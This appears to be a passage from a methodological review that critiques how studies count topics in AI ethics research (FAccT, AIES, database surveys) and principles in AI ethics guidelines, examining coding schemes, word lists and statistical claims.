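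The methods also divide subjects differently. Accountability had its own heading in the codebook, but in the automated results it shares a large catch-all community with social science and ethics. The codebook had no topic label for machine learning, but the automated methods show a focus on it, even though FAccT's stated aims cover systems of any kind.

One of the team's two citation databases had no FAccT papers from 2021, and the other missed many citation links. Both gave very similar results, so these gaps probably didn't create the main communities. Still, all the counts come from one team, which studied one conference and named the topics and communities itself. The counts' agreement on fairness would be stronger evidence if a second team had chosen the names without knowing the hand-coded results.

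### A word list that misleads

Laufer and colleagues also searched the papers for words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of words that psychologists associate with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Of the 48,473 matches, 35.0% were positive fairness words, 19.1% were loyalty words and 18.2% were authority words.

FAccT papers contained many words classed as "loyalty" or "authority", but the team concluded that authors were probably using them to discuss fairness, as in "protected group". The most common "loyalty" words were "group" and "community", and the "authority" words included "order" and "protect". A search for "values" would be just as unreliable for finding papers on what AI should ultimately value, because computer scientists also use the word for numbers.

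### FAccT and AIES beside other conferences

*Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse* (Acuna and Liang, 2021) examines whether the ethics conferences publish anything that computer science conferences don't. It compares 381 papers from FAccT and AIES with 14,179 from ten leading computer science conferences, including NeurIPS (machine learning) and CVPR (computer vision). All the papers date from 2018 to 2020.

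They gave each author the field in which that person had published most over the past ten years. They then measured how varied the fields at a conference were by their entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of authors in field i. Entropy is 0 if all authors come from one field, and about 1.39 (with natural logarithms) if they are evenly divided among four. The ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, had an average entropy of 1.88, compared with 1.38 for the other conferences. About 70% of authors at the ethics conferences came from computer science or AI, compared with 88% at the others. The variety of fields at the ethics conferences grew between 2018 and 2020, and the change differed significantly from that at the other conferences (p < 0.02).

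The conference poster by Acuna and Liang gives a standard error of 0.5 for the ethics conferences' average. With an error that large, the difference between 1.88 and 1.38 could easily be due to chance, but the poster also reports p < 0.0001, so 0.5 is probably a misprint for 0.05.

These numbers describe authors, while the abstract claims a rise in "topical diversity". Diversity of authors and of topics may well go together, but another paper on fairness in lending, written by a sociologist, would raise the entropy without adding a topic. The abstract also says that the ethics conferences cover topics "not represented in other venues". The poster lists a comparison of words and topics among its methods but gives no figures from it.

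The poster does report the overlap in authors. A quarter of the people who published at FAccT or AIES also published at one of the computer science conferences, but only 0.92% of the people who published at those conferences also published at FAccT or AIES. Both percentages describe the same group of people, and they differ so much because the computer science conferences had about 27 times as many authors. The overlap shows that the ethics conferences had not drawn many people away from the computer science conferences, but it is little evidence of how different their topics were.

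### Ethics words in the titles of AI papers

An older approach is to search mainstream AI papers for words related to ethics. In *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018), Prates, Avelar and Lamb searched the titles of 110,108 papers from AI, robotics and computer science conferences and journals. They looked for 28 words or phrases, including "ethics", "moral", "privacy", "unemployment" and "sentient". They dropped "control" and "social" from the list because roboticists write about control systems and many papers are about social networks, and they removed other irrelevant matches by hand.

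The AI and robotics conferences never had more than about 12 matches for ethics terms per 1,000 titles in any five-year period, while computing journals reached about 80. The researchers compared these counts with those for technical terms such as "deep learning" and concluded that the conferences gave ethics little attention.

Attention to ethics was probably low, but the list of 28 terms understates it, because the list lacks "fairness", "discrimination", "transparency" and "safety", and contains "bias" only in the phrase "machine bias". "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning", a 2016 NeurIPS paper, is the most-cited work in FAccT's community on fairness and machine learning, yet its title contains none of the 28 terms. The title does contain "supervised learning", which was on the list of fashionable technical terms, so the method would have counted the paper as evidence of topics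 competing with ethics.

Title searches also miss most of the papers whose abstracts use the search terms. When an ethics word appeared in an abstract, it also appeared in the title only 11.53% of the time, compared with 8.71% for technical terms. Prates and colleagues therefore argue that searching abstracts would widen the gap between technical and ethics terms. They also report that adding abstracts made almost no difference to how often ethics words matched at two of the conferences. That is hard to reconcile with the 11.53% figure, unless they calculated the frequencies for abstracts differently.

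The study dates from the year in which FAccT and AIES began, so it can't show how either conference changed AI research. Boraschi (2023) counted words in 481 FAccT paper titles from 2020 to 2023. "Fairness" stayed frequent throughout, while other topics rose and fell. This suggests that fairness did not fade as a topic soon after the hand count ended in 2021, although the frequency of a title word doesn't measure the share of papers that studied the subject.

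Some recent measures of "responsible AI" count things other than research. The responsible AI chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. This increase of more than half could have happened without any change in the number of ethics papers.

### What whole-database studies collect

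Other researchers search databases that cover every discipline. For *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2025), Qiu, Cheng and Huang found 6,084 articles from 2015 to 2025 in the Web of Science, a large index of academic publications. Each had words beginning with "artificial intelligen" and "ethic" in its title, abstract or keywords. They kept only English-language items that the database classes as articles, which excludes most conference papers, including most of those from FAccT and AIES.

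The list of journals shows how broad this search was. *AI & Society* came first with 220 articles, but the medical journal *BMJ Open* was second with 98. *BMJ Open* publishes many plans for medical studies, whose abstracts have a standard "Ethics and dissemination" heading. A plan to test an AI tool for reading scans could therefore match the search just by stating that an ethics board had approved it. The published figures don't show how many of the 98 articles matched for this reason.

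The keywords look very different from the topics at FAccT. The 20 that Qiu and colleagues list include "health", "higher education" and "care", but not fairness, accountability or transparency. This is partly because the software counted different wordings separately. "Artificial intelligence", "ai" and "artificial intelligence (ai)" take up three of the 20 places, and work on fairness could be split in the same way among "algorithmic fairness", "bias" and "discrimination". The larger reason is probably that the corpus has many articles on medicine and education.

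Qiu and colleagues also divided their networks into clusters and treated a modularity above 0.3 as a sign of distinct groups. Networks with few links can easily exceed that threshold. A chain of 100 papers, each linked only to the next, has no real groups, but cutting it into ten equal pieces gives a modularity of about 0.81. Their network of institutions scored 0.76 after software had removed weaker links, leaving 174 links among 131 institutions. The clusters may still be real, but the score isn't good evidence for them.

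Nick Bostrom's citation count seems to bear on the ultimate-value question. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, is the third most-cited author in the network, with 245 citations. The article attributes all of them to his book *Superintelligence*, but the table counts citations by author, so some may be to his other writings. Even if each citation came from a different article, those articles would make up only 4% of the corpus, and an article can cite Bostrom briefly but mainly discuss another topic, such as hospital software.

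### Are the phases in the data?

Both of the larger database studies divide the history of AI ethics into phases. Gao, Haverly and colleagues (2024), in *AI Ethics*, searched Scopus, another large index, for articles from 2004 to 2023. They used 2,457 articles to trace how the field began and a narrower set of 759 to trace its later development.

| Study and basis | First phase | Second phase | Third phase |
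|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, keywords | 2004–2013 | 2014–2019 | 2020 onwards |
| Qiu and colleagues, number of articles | 2000–2014 | 2015–2019 | 2020–2025 |
| Qiu and colleagues, sudden rises in keywords | 2015–2017 | 2018–2021 | 2022–2023 |

Gao and colleagues take 2014 as the year AI ethics became an academic discipline, because they found the term "AI ethics" once that year and 148 times in 2022. Use of the term did grow, but a single use is a weak reason to choose 2014. They also explain that earlier authors wrote about "machine ethics" or "information ethics", and that some computer scientists avoided the term "artificial intelligence" while its reputation was poor. The 2014 boundary therefore partly reflects a change of name. "Friendly AI" was already a prominent keyword in 2004, so some people were discussing the goals of advanced AI during what the study calls the incubation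 phase.

The second boundary depends even more on interpretation. According to Gao and colleagues, researchers spent 2014 to 2019 trying to make AI resemble an ethical human, then turned to making it "human-centric". They cite keywords such as "fairness", "transparency" and "explainable" for the earlier phase, and "bias", "discrimination", "opacity" and "XAI" (explainable AI) for the later one. These are largely the same subjects under other names. At FAccT, discrimination between groups was already the most common fairness subtopic in the hand count that began in 2018.

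Growth alone can also make keywords look new. Suppose 1% of papers used the keyword "opacity" every year. The chance of seeing it would be 1% in a year with one paper and 77% (1 − 0.99¹⁴⁸) in a year with 148 papers. The keyword would seem to emerge late even though interest in it had never changed.

Qiu and colleagues give two sets of dates for the same literature, and neither is secure. They report that yearly publications rose from 11 in 2017 to 84 in 2021. If no earlier year had more than 84, then about 5,500 of their 6,084 articles must have appeared after 2021, or roughly 1,600 a year. Such a jump is hard to believe, so the yearly figures probably come from a different search than the 6,084 articles did.

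Their other dates come from an algorithm that detects bursts, periods when a keyword suddenly becomes more frequent. The bursts overlap heavily. The burst for "machine ethics", which they place in the first phase, lasted from 2017 to 2022, and the one for "big data" from 2018 to 2022. They chose how to group the keywords, since the algorithm gives only a start and an end for each. The burst for "ethics" begins in 2015, the first year of the corpus, so that date may only reflect where the data start.

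The two studies also date the same topics differently. Gao and colleagues place accountability and transparency between 2014 and 2019, while Qiu and colleagues find bursts for both topics in 2022 and 2023. Both can be right, because Gao's team recorded when authors began to use a keyword regularly and Qiu's team recorded when its use rose sharply.

The data support the claim that the literature and the use of the name "AI ethics" grew rapidly. To show that the field's interests changed in 2020, researchers would have to merge keywords that mean the same thing, calculate each subject's share of the papers published each year, and check whether 2020 stands out more than 2018 or 2022.

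## Are the papers about concrete harms or abstract principles?

In the largest hand count on this question, Birhane and colleagues labelled 272 of 526 FAccT and AIES papers from 2018 to 2021 (52%) as concrete and the other 254 as abstract. The "abstract" label covers both proofs about fairness measures and thought experiments about superintelligence, so the count doesn't show how many papers dealt with the values of advanced AI.

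### How a paper gets its scores

The team scored each paper on concreteness, disparity and explicitness, with kappas above 0.9 on all three measures.

A paper counts as concrete if it approaches ethics through an existing application, particular groups of people or a specific culture. It counts as abstract if that context is missing, for example because the authors assume universal principles, reason from a hypothetical case or treat fairness mainly as mathematics.

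Disparity is about disparate impact, which is harm that falls more heavily on some groups than on others. It has five values:

- Strong: disparate impact is the paper's main subject.
- Medium: the paper deals with it substantially, but has another main aim.
- Weak: the paper mentions it, perhaps in passing.
- Agnostic: the paper doesn't mention it.
- Inadequate: the paper treats the subject naively, or the work itself could harm disadvantaged groups.

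Only papers rated strong, medium or weak are classed as explicit or implicit. A paper is explicit if it names the groups that suffer the harm, and implicit if it discusses harm without naming them.

These invented papers would probably score as follows:

| Invented paper | Concreteness | Disparity | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital program overlooks poor patients | Concrete | Strong | Explicit |
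| A proof that two fairness measures conflict for any two groups | Abstract | Weak | Implicit |
| A citizens' panel should write a chatbot's rules | Concrete | Agnostic | Not scored |
| A superhuman AI should promote the welfare of every creature able to suffer | Abstract | Agnostic | Not scored |

The last paper's disparity score depends on which definition of "agnostic" a coder uses. The written definition covers only papers that mention no impact on individuals or groups, which would exclude this one because a superhuman AI would certainly affect individuals. But when the team reports its results, it describes agnostic papers as those that mention no *disparate* impact, and this paper fits that description.

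### More concrete papers at AIES, little change at FAccT

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIES: papers | 81 | 68 | 71 | 99 | 319 |
| AIES: concrete | 38% | 51% | 32% | 64% | 48% |
| AIES: no disparate impact | 70% | 61% | 39% | 34% | 50% |
| FAccT: papers | 16 | 41 | 69 | 81 | 207 |
| FAccT: concrete | 56% | 49% | 68% | 54% | 58% |
| FAccT: no disparate impact | 12% | 32% | 28% | 22% | 25% |

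The share of all papers about concrete harms rose from 41% in 2018 to 59% in 2021. The rise came from AIES, since FAccT's share was about the same in 2021 as in 2018. FAccT had the higher share over the full four years, but AIES had overtaken it by 2021.

Across both conferences, 40% of the papers mentioned no disparate impact, 31% were rated weak on it and 17% medium. Another 47 papers (9%) were rated strong in the published counts, which leaves about 14 that were rated inadequate or had no score. The share rated medium or strong grew from 12% in 2018 to 37% in 2021.

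Only 169 papers, about a third of the total, named a group. Race came up in 102 of them and gender in 89. Age was third with 14, and disability came up in five. Some entries are not very specific. "Race" is a characteristic and doesn't show which people a paper was about, and five entries say only "marginalised groups", although the label was meant for papers that name the group.

Newer research is vague in the same way. *Whose Safety?* identified 254 papers from 2020 to 2025 that focused on race, and 137 of them referred only to "racial or ethnic minorities". Language models classified the papers from their titles and abstracts alone, so some of the full papers may be more specific.

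### Did AIES turn away from speculative work?

AIES invited papers on human-level AI from the beginning. The number of abstract papers fell from 50 of 81 in its first year to 36 of 99 in 2021. A paper on what a highly capable AI should ultimately value would nearly always count as abstract, so such papers may well have become rarer at AIES too.

The figures don't prove it, because nobody counted those papers separately. If there were three among the 50 abstract papers of 2018 and six among the 36 of 2021, their share of all AIES papers would have risen from about 4% to 6% while the abstract share fell from 62% to 36%.

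The timing is another reason for doubt. The share of AIES papers labelled abstract peaked in 2020, at 48 of 71 (68%), so the whole net fall since 2018 happened in one year. A count that stopped in 2020 would have shown AIES becoming more abstract. A single year's change can come from a different call for papers or a different set of reviewers.

Only 28 AIES papers in 2020 were scored as agnostic on disparity, so at least 20 of the 48 abstract papers that year had a different disparity score. Many of those were probably mathematical work on fairness between groups rather than essays about the distant future.

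*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, whose corpus runs to July 2025, reports that only safety papers, and none from FAccT or AIES, tried to imagine a world after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). This suggests that such speculation is rare at the ethics conferences. But the finding comes from titles and abstracts and isn't broken down by year, so it can't show a decline. Researchers can also ask what an AI should value without imagining the world it would create.

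### The argument against speculation

Birhane and colleagues prefer concrete work partly because of the history of ethics. Western moral philosophy has mostly looked for principles that hold at all times and places. In their view, it used the privileged white Western man as the model for everyone. They warn that speculation in this tradition, for example about superintelligence, can draw attention in AI ethics away from people whom AI is already harming.

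Those harms fall on particular people in particular places. In the 1960s, police in Kansas City began using a computer system to help decide where to send officers. The system used the race of people arrested and the number of crimes in each area, and it led to heavier surveillance of the city's Black population. Looking at the city's segregated neighbourhoods might have revealed the problem, but applying a general principle that police should use resources efficiently would not have.

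The team's most detailed evidence is about COMPAS, the risk scores for criminal defendants. Many FAccT and AIES papers cite the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation of these scores. According to the team, most of those papers did not address why American society treats some groups as more likely to commit crimes, and many did not address whether better scores would still harm marginalised people. Instead, they often focused on making the predictions fairer. The team adds that this focus on better scores draws attention away from questions such as how to help people return to society after prison.

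This is a good example of abstraction hiding the people concerned, but it involves mathematical fairness applied to a tool already in use. The study didn't count papers on superintelligence or analyze them in a similar way. Its evidence therefore supports the criticism of mathematical fairness much better than the claim that speculation takes attention away from present harms. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026), which makes a similar complaint about research on robot rights, acknowledges that its data don't show speculative ethics displacing research on algorithmic harm.

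*The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (2023) goes further. It treats worries about superintelligence and machine consciousness as extensions of ethical concerns that people can already observe, and concludes that researchers should study the observable cases instead. If that is right, speculation is unnecessary even when it distracts nobody. The argument works for some questions, such as whether a future AI will serve only its owner, because researchers can learn a lot about that from how companies design their products now. It works less well for the question of whether anyone should give an AI values that later generations could not revise. There is no existing case to study, because companies can rewrite the rules of present products.

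### What a hypothetical can test

People may have to settle some practical questions about a system before it exists, when hypothetical cases are the only ones available. I think this is the best reply to Birhane and colleagues. A thought experiment tests a proposition by deduction, as *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) explains, so it doesn't matter how likely the imagined scenario is.

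One proposal is that a highly capable AI should do whatever most people want. If most people wanted to enslave a minority and the AI could do it for them, the proposal would require it to. Anyone who thinks the AI should refuse has to give up the proposal or add an exception. No survey of chatbot users could settle this, although people from groups that have suffered under a majority might think of the objection sooner.

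The example of the enslaved minority also avoids a common criticism of speculative ethics, because it makes no forecast. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) traces that criticism mainly to Alfred Nordmann and says it is aimed at attempts to assess a technology's specific consequences at a very early stage, when nobody knows the probabilities. Even Nordmann has accepted, in work with Arie Rip, that ethics needs some controlled speculation.

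Forecasts can be useful too, because researchers who wait for a concrete case have less time to prepare. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) argued at FAccT that researchers should anticipate harms from systems that pursue goals over long periods with few instructions and little human involvement. Such systems were not yet in widespread public use. By the following year, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), large technology companies were building AI assistants into platforms with billions of users. Chan and colleagues also expected many of the harms to fall on marginalised people, so speculative work can share the central concern of Birhane and colleagues.

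*Dark Speculation* (2025) gives a more general reason to look ahead, which is that people tend to assume nothing worse can happen than what already has. A field that studied only documented harms would be making that assumption.

Hypotheticals also have limits. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) describes them mainly as a way to draw out intuitions, and calls it a mistake to use moral dilemmas to verify that an AI system makes good moral decisions. *AI-Assisted Ethics?* (2023) warns that conclusions from thought experiments may not carry over to real systems, such as those for dementia care, and that the prejudices of whoever invents the scenario can affect the reasoning. The enslavement example shows that majority rule needs an exception, but not how to build an AI that recognises when the exception applies.

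Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) draw a more useful distinction than abstract versus concrete in *Abstracted Away*. They accept that all abstraction leaves out details, and object to it when the missing details matter for the purpose. One of their examples is a data science course that had students delete unusual medical records before modelling insurance risk. The patients removed were likely to belong to groups that the model's errors would hurt most. By this standard, the enslavement example can leave out which company built the AI, but a paper on fair risk scores can't omit why the police arrest some people more often than others.

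### The judgement in the codebook

Birhane and colleagues' codebook reflects their view of what good research is. The labels "strong" and "weak" sound like grades for quality, but they record how much attention a paper pays to disparate impact. The team could have used "main subject" and "brief mention" instead and gotten the same counts.

The label "inadequate", which the team added late in developing the scheme, requires an outright judgment. One paper that received it modelled the effects of affirmative action in university admissions. Its authors said they had not accounted for past inequity, and the team thought this omission risked making the work "anti-equity". Another reader might have rated the paper medium or strong, because it studies a policy meant to help disadvantaged groups.

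The same judgement affects the conclusion. The team infers an "overall inadequacy of AI Ethics scholarship" from its finding that most papers were agnostic or weak. That follows only if a good ethics paper should normally discuss disparate impact. There are strong reasons to expect this of a paper on lending or policing, but a paper on whether a superhuman AI should consider animals' welfare could be excellent without it.

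High agreement between coders doesn't remove the judgement involved in writing the rules, because kappa measures only whether two people apply those rules in the same way. If a codebook labelled every paper without an equation "superficial", two coders would agree almost perfectly, but much of the research that Birhane and colleagues admire would be labelled superficial. *Whose Safety?* acknowledges this problem and calls its definitions "our main design decision". It reports that 78% of ethics papers mention harm to people, compared with 11% of safety papers. But it defines ethics papers as research on harms to people and groups, so part of the gap follows from the definition. The second language model that checked its labels received the same definitions, so the check could not test them.

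Birhane and colleagues found one paper compelling but hard to fit into the "fairness" template that most FAccT and AIES papers follow, and they attributed the difficulty to their own coding scheme. The paper examined what China's Social Credit System treats as "good" and "bad" behaviour and how moral conduct is connected to material rewards. It was hard to classify even though the system was real, because it examined which values a system enforces, while the coding scheme mainly recorded whom a system harms. A paper on the values of a future AI would have been easier to label, as abstract and agnostic, but those labels would record only what the paper left out.

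## Which principles do AI ethics guidelines name most often?

Transparency is the most common principle in both the best-known count of AI ethics guidelines, which covers 84 documents up to April 2019, and a larger count of 200 documents from 2014 to 2022. Fairness, safety, accountability and privacy come next, in an order that varies by study. Fewer guidelines include principles about what AI is for, such as doing good or protecting the environment, and their share depends heavily on how each study defines its categories.

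### Eleven principles in 84 documents

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, asked whether organisations around the world were coming to agree on what ethical AI requires. They searched for guidelines in four steps:

1. They went through four web pages that collect links to guidelines and found 27 documents.
2. They ran six Google searches, with phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and checked the first 200 results of each. This added 28 documents.
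3. They followed up references in the documents they already had, which added 17.
4. They watched for new documents until 23 April 2019 and added 12.

To be included in the corpus, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI in its title or description, and express a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. The corpus therefore includes documents that aren't codes of ethics, such as a report by a House of Lords committee and the US government's research plan for AI.

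One researcher then tagged every relevant passage. Of the 3,457 tags, 1,180 concerned ethical principles, and two researchers grouped these into 11 principles. They started without a fixed list of principles but relied on the philosophical literature to form and name the groups. They do not report kappa, a measure of agreement between coders.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share | Some of the words under it |
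|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | Explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | Equality, non-bias, diversity, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% | Safety, security, harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | Accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% | Personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | 49% | Well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | Consent, choice, empowerment |
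| Trust | 28 | 33% | Trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | Environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | Dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | Social security, cohesion |

Some later papers give transparency's share as 86%, but 73 out of 84 is 86.9%.

Beneficence, the principle that AI should do good, appears in 41 documents, compared with 60 for non-maleficence, the principle that it should do no harm. The team's explanations are that people tend to give more weight to bad outcomes and that organisations may want to keep developers in check. Some of the gap may also come from the labels, since non-maleficence includes "security". A company that promises to protect its software from hackers counts under non-maleficence even if it takes no view on what AI is for.

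The three least common principles are sustainability, solidarity and dignity. Sustainability is mostly about the environment and energy use. Solidarity usually means protecting people whose jobs AI threatens, or sharing AI's benefits more widely. Guidelines that mention dignity rarely define it.

### Seventeen principles in 200 documents

In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) used a corpus more than twice as large. They combined two public lists of guidelines, removed duplicates and searched the web for more. Their 200 documents come from 37 countries and are in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish. Each team member coded a share of the documents, and one member then reviewed all of them.

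The most common principles were transparency (82.5%), security (78%), justice (75.5%), privacy (68.5%) and accountability (67%), according to The Week's *Challenges in implementing 'normative' AI guidelines, say researchers* (2023). The least common were labour rights (19.5%), truthfulness (8.5%), intellectual property (7%) and the rights of children and adolescents (6%).

The method partly determines the bottom of this list. A principle got its own category only if more than ten of the 200 documents named it, so no listed principle could have a share below 5.5%. Children's rights, with 12 documents, only just qualified. If ten guidelines had named animal welfare, the team would have counted it under a broader category such as sustainability, which includes the well-being of non-human life.

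Fjeld and colleagues (2020) sorted 36 documents into eight themes in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*. The table compares the five principles that lead in the two larger studies, using the nearest matching labels:

| Principle | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents | Corrêa and colleagues, 200 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 82.5% |
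| Fairness or justice | 81% | 100% | 75.5% |
| Safety, security or avoiding harm | 71% | 81% | 78% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 97% | 67% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 68.5% |

All five themes appear in more than half of the documents in every study, but the figures are otherwise hard to compare. The share of documents that mention privacy ranges from 56% to 97%. Every theme is more common in the smallest corpus, which leaves out documents on neighbouring fields such as robotics and data science.

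Corrêa and colleagues also classified each document by the dangers that motivated it. They classed 47% as short-term, which covers problems such as discrimination and loss of privacy, 2% as long-term, which covers hypothetical risks such as superintelligent AI, and 52% as both. The 2% is probably rounded, since they elsewhere give the long-term share as 1.5%, or three documents. A document could be classed as both for discussing lost jobs, autonomous weapons or the environment, so the 52% does not measure interest in advanced AI.

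The team found that 98% of the documents proposed non-binding guidelines and 4.5% (nine documents) proposed legally binding rules. A document could do both. The team's figures imply that all nine came from governments, though fewer than one in five government documents proposed binding rules. These figures don't measure how much AI law exists, because the team searched for phrases like "AI principles" and "AI guidelines", which a statute need not contain.

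### What word counts add

Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping AI Ethics*, used software to analyse the full texts of 436 documents. They started with 730 documents listed in earlier studies or repositories, then dropped those that they couldn't access, that weren't final English versions, that didn't discuss AI and its ethics, or that only described the state of affairs without recommending anything. To check these decisions, they coded about a tenth of the documents a second time. Agreement between coders was 0.71 on Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two coders.

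Ethics charters have a reputation for being short, but about a fifth of these documents exceed 10,000 words, or around 20 pages.

Counting words looks more objective than coding by hand, but the choice of words matters just as much. In the same 436 documents, fairness can have three very different shares:

- A form of the word "fair" occurs in 72%.
- The team's own fairness theme, with the keywords "fairness", "algorithmic fairness" and "bias", covers 48%.
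- The words that Jobin and colleagues listed under justice and fairness pick out only 78 documents, or 18%.

The last figure is lower even though that list is much longer, so one matching word can't have been enough for a document to count. Likewise, the word "privacy" occurs in 305 documents, but only 106 match the privacy theme. Gornet and colleagues don't explain how many matching words a document needed.

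With these word lists, trust rises from eighth place to first, with 279 documents (64%), and freedom and autonomy fall to last place, with 25 (6%). This probably reflects the lists more than the guidelines. Trust has a single keyword, while freedom and autonomy have seven between them. (Transparency has eight and still comes second, so the length of the list isn't the whole explanation.)

Another of the team's tables can't be a simple count, because it lists 43,669 occurrences of the phrase "artificial intelligence", while a neighbouring table lists only 14,702 of the word "artificial".

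The team also looked for topics without using a list of principles. They cut the texts into 40-word segments and grouped those with similar vocabulary, which produced six groups: two technical, two on laws and policies, one on business and innovation, and one too general to name. These are kinds of writing more than ethical principles. Documents on transparency or trust were spread across the six groups in much the same way as the whole corpus, which suggests that engineers, regulators and companies all use those words.

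For the semantic graphs, the team linked phrases that occurred together more often than chance would explain, and used the Louvain algorithm to find clusters. In one version, they kept only phrases that were frequent in some documents but rare in most others. This removed "human rights", "human dignity", fairness and ethics from the graph. The filter drops subjects that nearly everyone writes about, so their absence doesn't mean that guidelines neglect them. Rare subjects can drop out too, as they can in a topic model.

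### Governments, companies and campaigners

*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) compares AI ethics documents from different kinds of organisation. Its category of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) also includes universities and professional associations. The team coded 112 documents from January 2016 to July 2019 for 25 topics. A topic scored 0 if absent, 1 if mentioned in passing, and 2 if it had its own section or principle or a fuller discussion. Two people coded each document separately, then settled their differences in meetings that took more than 40 hours in total.

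| | Public sector | NGOs | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |
| Average number of topics (of 25) | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Average score over all 25 topics | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |

Company documents discuss fewer topics than those of the other two groups, but they treat the topics they cover about as fully, relative to their length. Counting only the topics that each document covers, the averages for all three groups lie between about 1.5 and 1.63. Companies seem to treat ethics more superficially when the average also includes a zero for every topic a document leaves out. The team deliberately didn't penalise short documents, so a one-sentence principle on a one-page code could score 2.

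The groups also have different priorities. Governments pay more attention to unemployment and economic growth. NGOs write more about accountability, misinformation and hostile uses of AI than companies do. Companies give relatively high priority to trust, transparency and bias. Schiff and colleagues note that companies can claim to solve some of these problems with technical fixes. The companies' emphasis may be self-serving, or they may be describing the problems they can do something about.

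More than half of the public documents discussed in detail how a particular law applied to AI, compared with a third of the NGO documents and a fifth of the company documents. About three quarters of the public documents came from processes that involved several organisations or outside contributors, while about three quarters of the company documents came from a single organisation or small committee. The team could judge this only from the documents, so a company that consulted widely without mentioning it would count as closed.

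Corrêa and colleagues found that governments named transparency most often (89.5% of documents), companies named reliability (87.5%) and civil society organisations named fairness (88.2%). These shares correspond to about 43 of 48, 42 of 48 and 30 of 34 documents. A difference of one or two documents could change which principle comes first in a group, so these rankings are weaker evidence than the scores for 25 topics that the groups have different priorities.

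Artificial general intelligence and existential threats, counted as one topic, were among the least covered of the 25. Most documents that discussed them described these concerns as uncertain or unrealistic. A keyword search can't distinguish documents that dismiss a concern from those that share it. Gornet and colleagues found "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence" in 7% of their documents, but some of these may have mentioned it only to dismiss it.

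### One sentence, five codebooks

Suppose a guideline contains the sentence "AI should benefit humanity". The five studies would probably file it as follows:

| Study | Label | What else the label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | Beneficence | Well-being, peace, the common good |
| Fjeld and colleagues | Promotion of human values | Human flourishing, access to technology |
| Corrêa and colleagues | Beneficence/non-maleficence | Avoiding harm |
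| Schiff and colleagues | Social responsibility | The public good, welfare |
| Gornet and colleagues, own themes | None | |

In the first study, the sentence would count towards a principle that ranks sixth, found in 49% of the documents. In Fjeld and colleagues' study, it would belong to a theme found in 69% of documents, the joint lowest share of the eight themes. In the study by Schiff and colleagues, it would count towards social responsibility, which has the highest average score of the 25 topics, although the team likens it to beneficence. Depending on which study they read, someone could conclude that half of all guidelines leave out the good AI might do, or that this good matters most to the people who write them.

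Corrêa and colleagues count doing good and avoiding harm as one category, so readers can't tell from their total how many documents say only that AI should be safe. Their coders might also have put such a statement under "human-centeredness/alignment", the idea that AI should follow human values. The team describes this category as a catch-all that many documents fill with other principles, such as privacy and freedom.

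Gornet and colleagues' own four themes are fairness, explainable AI, regulation and AGI. The sentence contains none of their keywords, so it would not be counted under any of them.

The position of the sentence also matters. Schiff and colleagues would score it 2 if it were one of five principles in a one-page company code, but 1 if it appeared only in the foreword of a 100-page government strategy. The other hand counts record only whether a principle is present, so they would count both documents equally.

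The 84-document study counts each of these documents once under beneficence, even though they disagree about whose interests matter. Some companies stress benefits for customers, several documents refer to humanity or to everyone, and the Montréal Declaration, which came out of a Canadian university, includes all sentient creatures.

### Why agreement on a word is not agreement on a value

People can agree on a principle only if it rules something out. Two of the documents in Corrêa and colleagues' corpus define fairness differently. In a paper by the Internet Society, an organisation that promotes internet access, fairness means that AI gives everyone social and economic opportunities. In the principles of New Zealand's AI Forum, an industry and research association, it means that AI systems do not unjustly harm people.

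An excellent AI tutor that only rich families can afford would fail the first definition, since most children don't get the opportunity, but it could satisfy the second because it harms nobody directly. Both documents count towards the 75.5% for justice, even though their definitions could conflict in cases like this.

Guidelines also differ in what they mean by other principles. Most that call for accountability hold developers responsible for what they build, but a few also hold users or even algorithms responsible. One IBM guide recommends that designers align AI with the norms and values of their users, which would let a system for one group follow values that another group rejects. Jobin's team counted documents under "trust" whether they called for more public trust in AI or, in one case, warned against trusting it too much.

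Guidelines that define fairness and privacy identically can still differ on which should take priority when they conflict. For example, a developer may need more personal data from a minority group to make a medical system work equally well for its members, which helps fairness but may harm privacy. A list of principles doesn't settle such conflicts unless the principles are ranked. Jobin and colleagues report that guidelines are converging on five principles but diverge on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to apply them.

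Shared words still have some use, because a government that has promised transparency has to explain itself when it keeps an algorithm secret, even if it never defined the term. The counts also support negative conclusions better than positive ones. If a careful hand coder finds nothing on solidarity in 78 of 84 documents, those documents probably don't share a hidden agreement about it, whereas 68 documents that mention fairness may contain several conflicting ideas of it.

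### What a single document counts for

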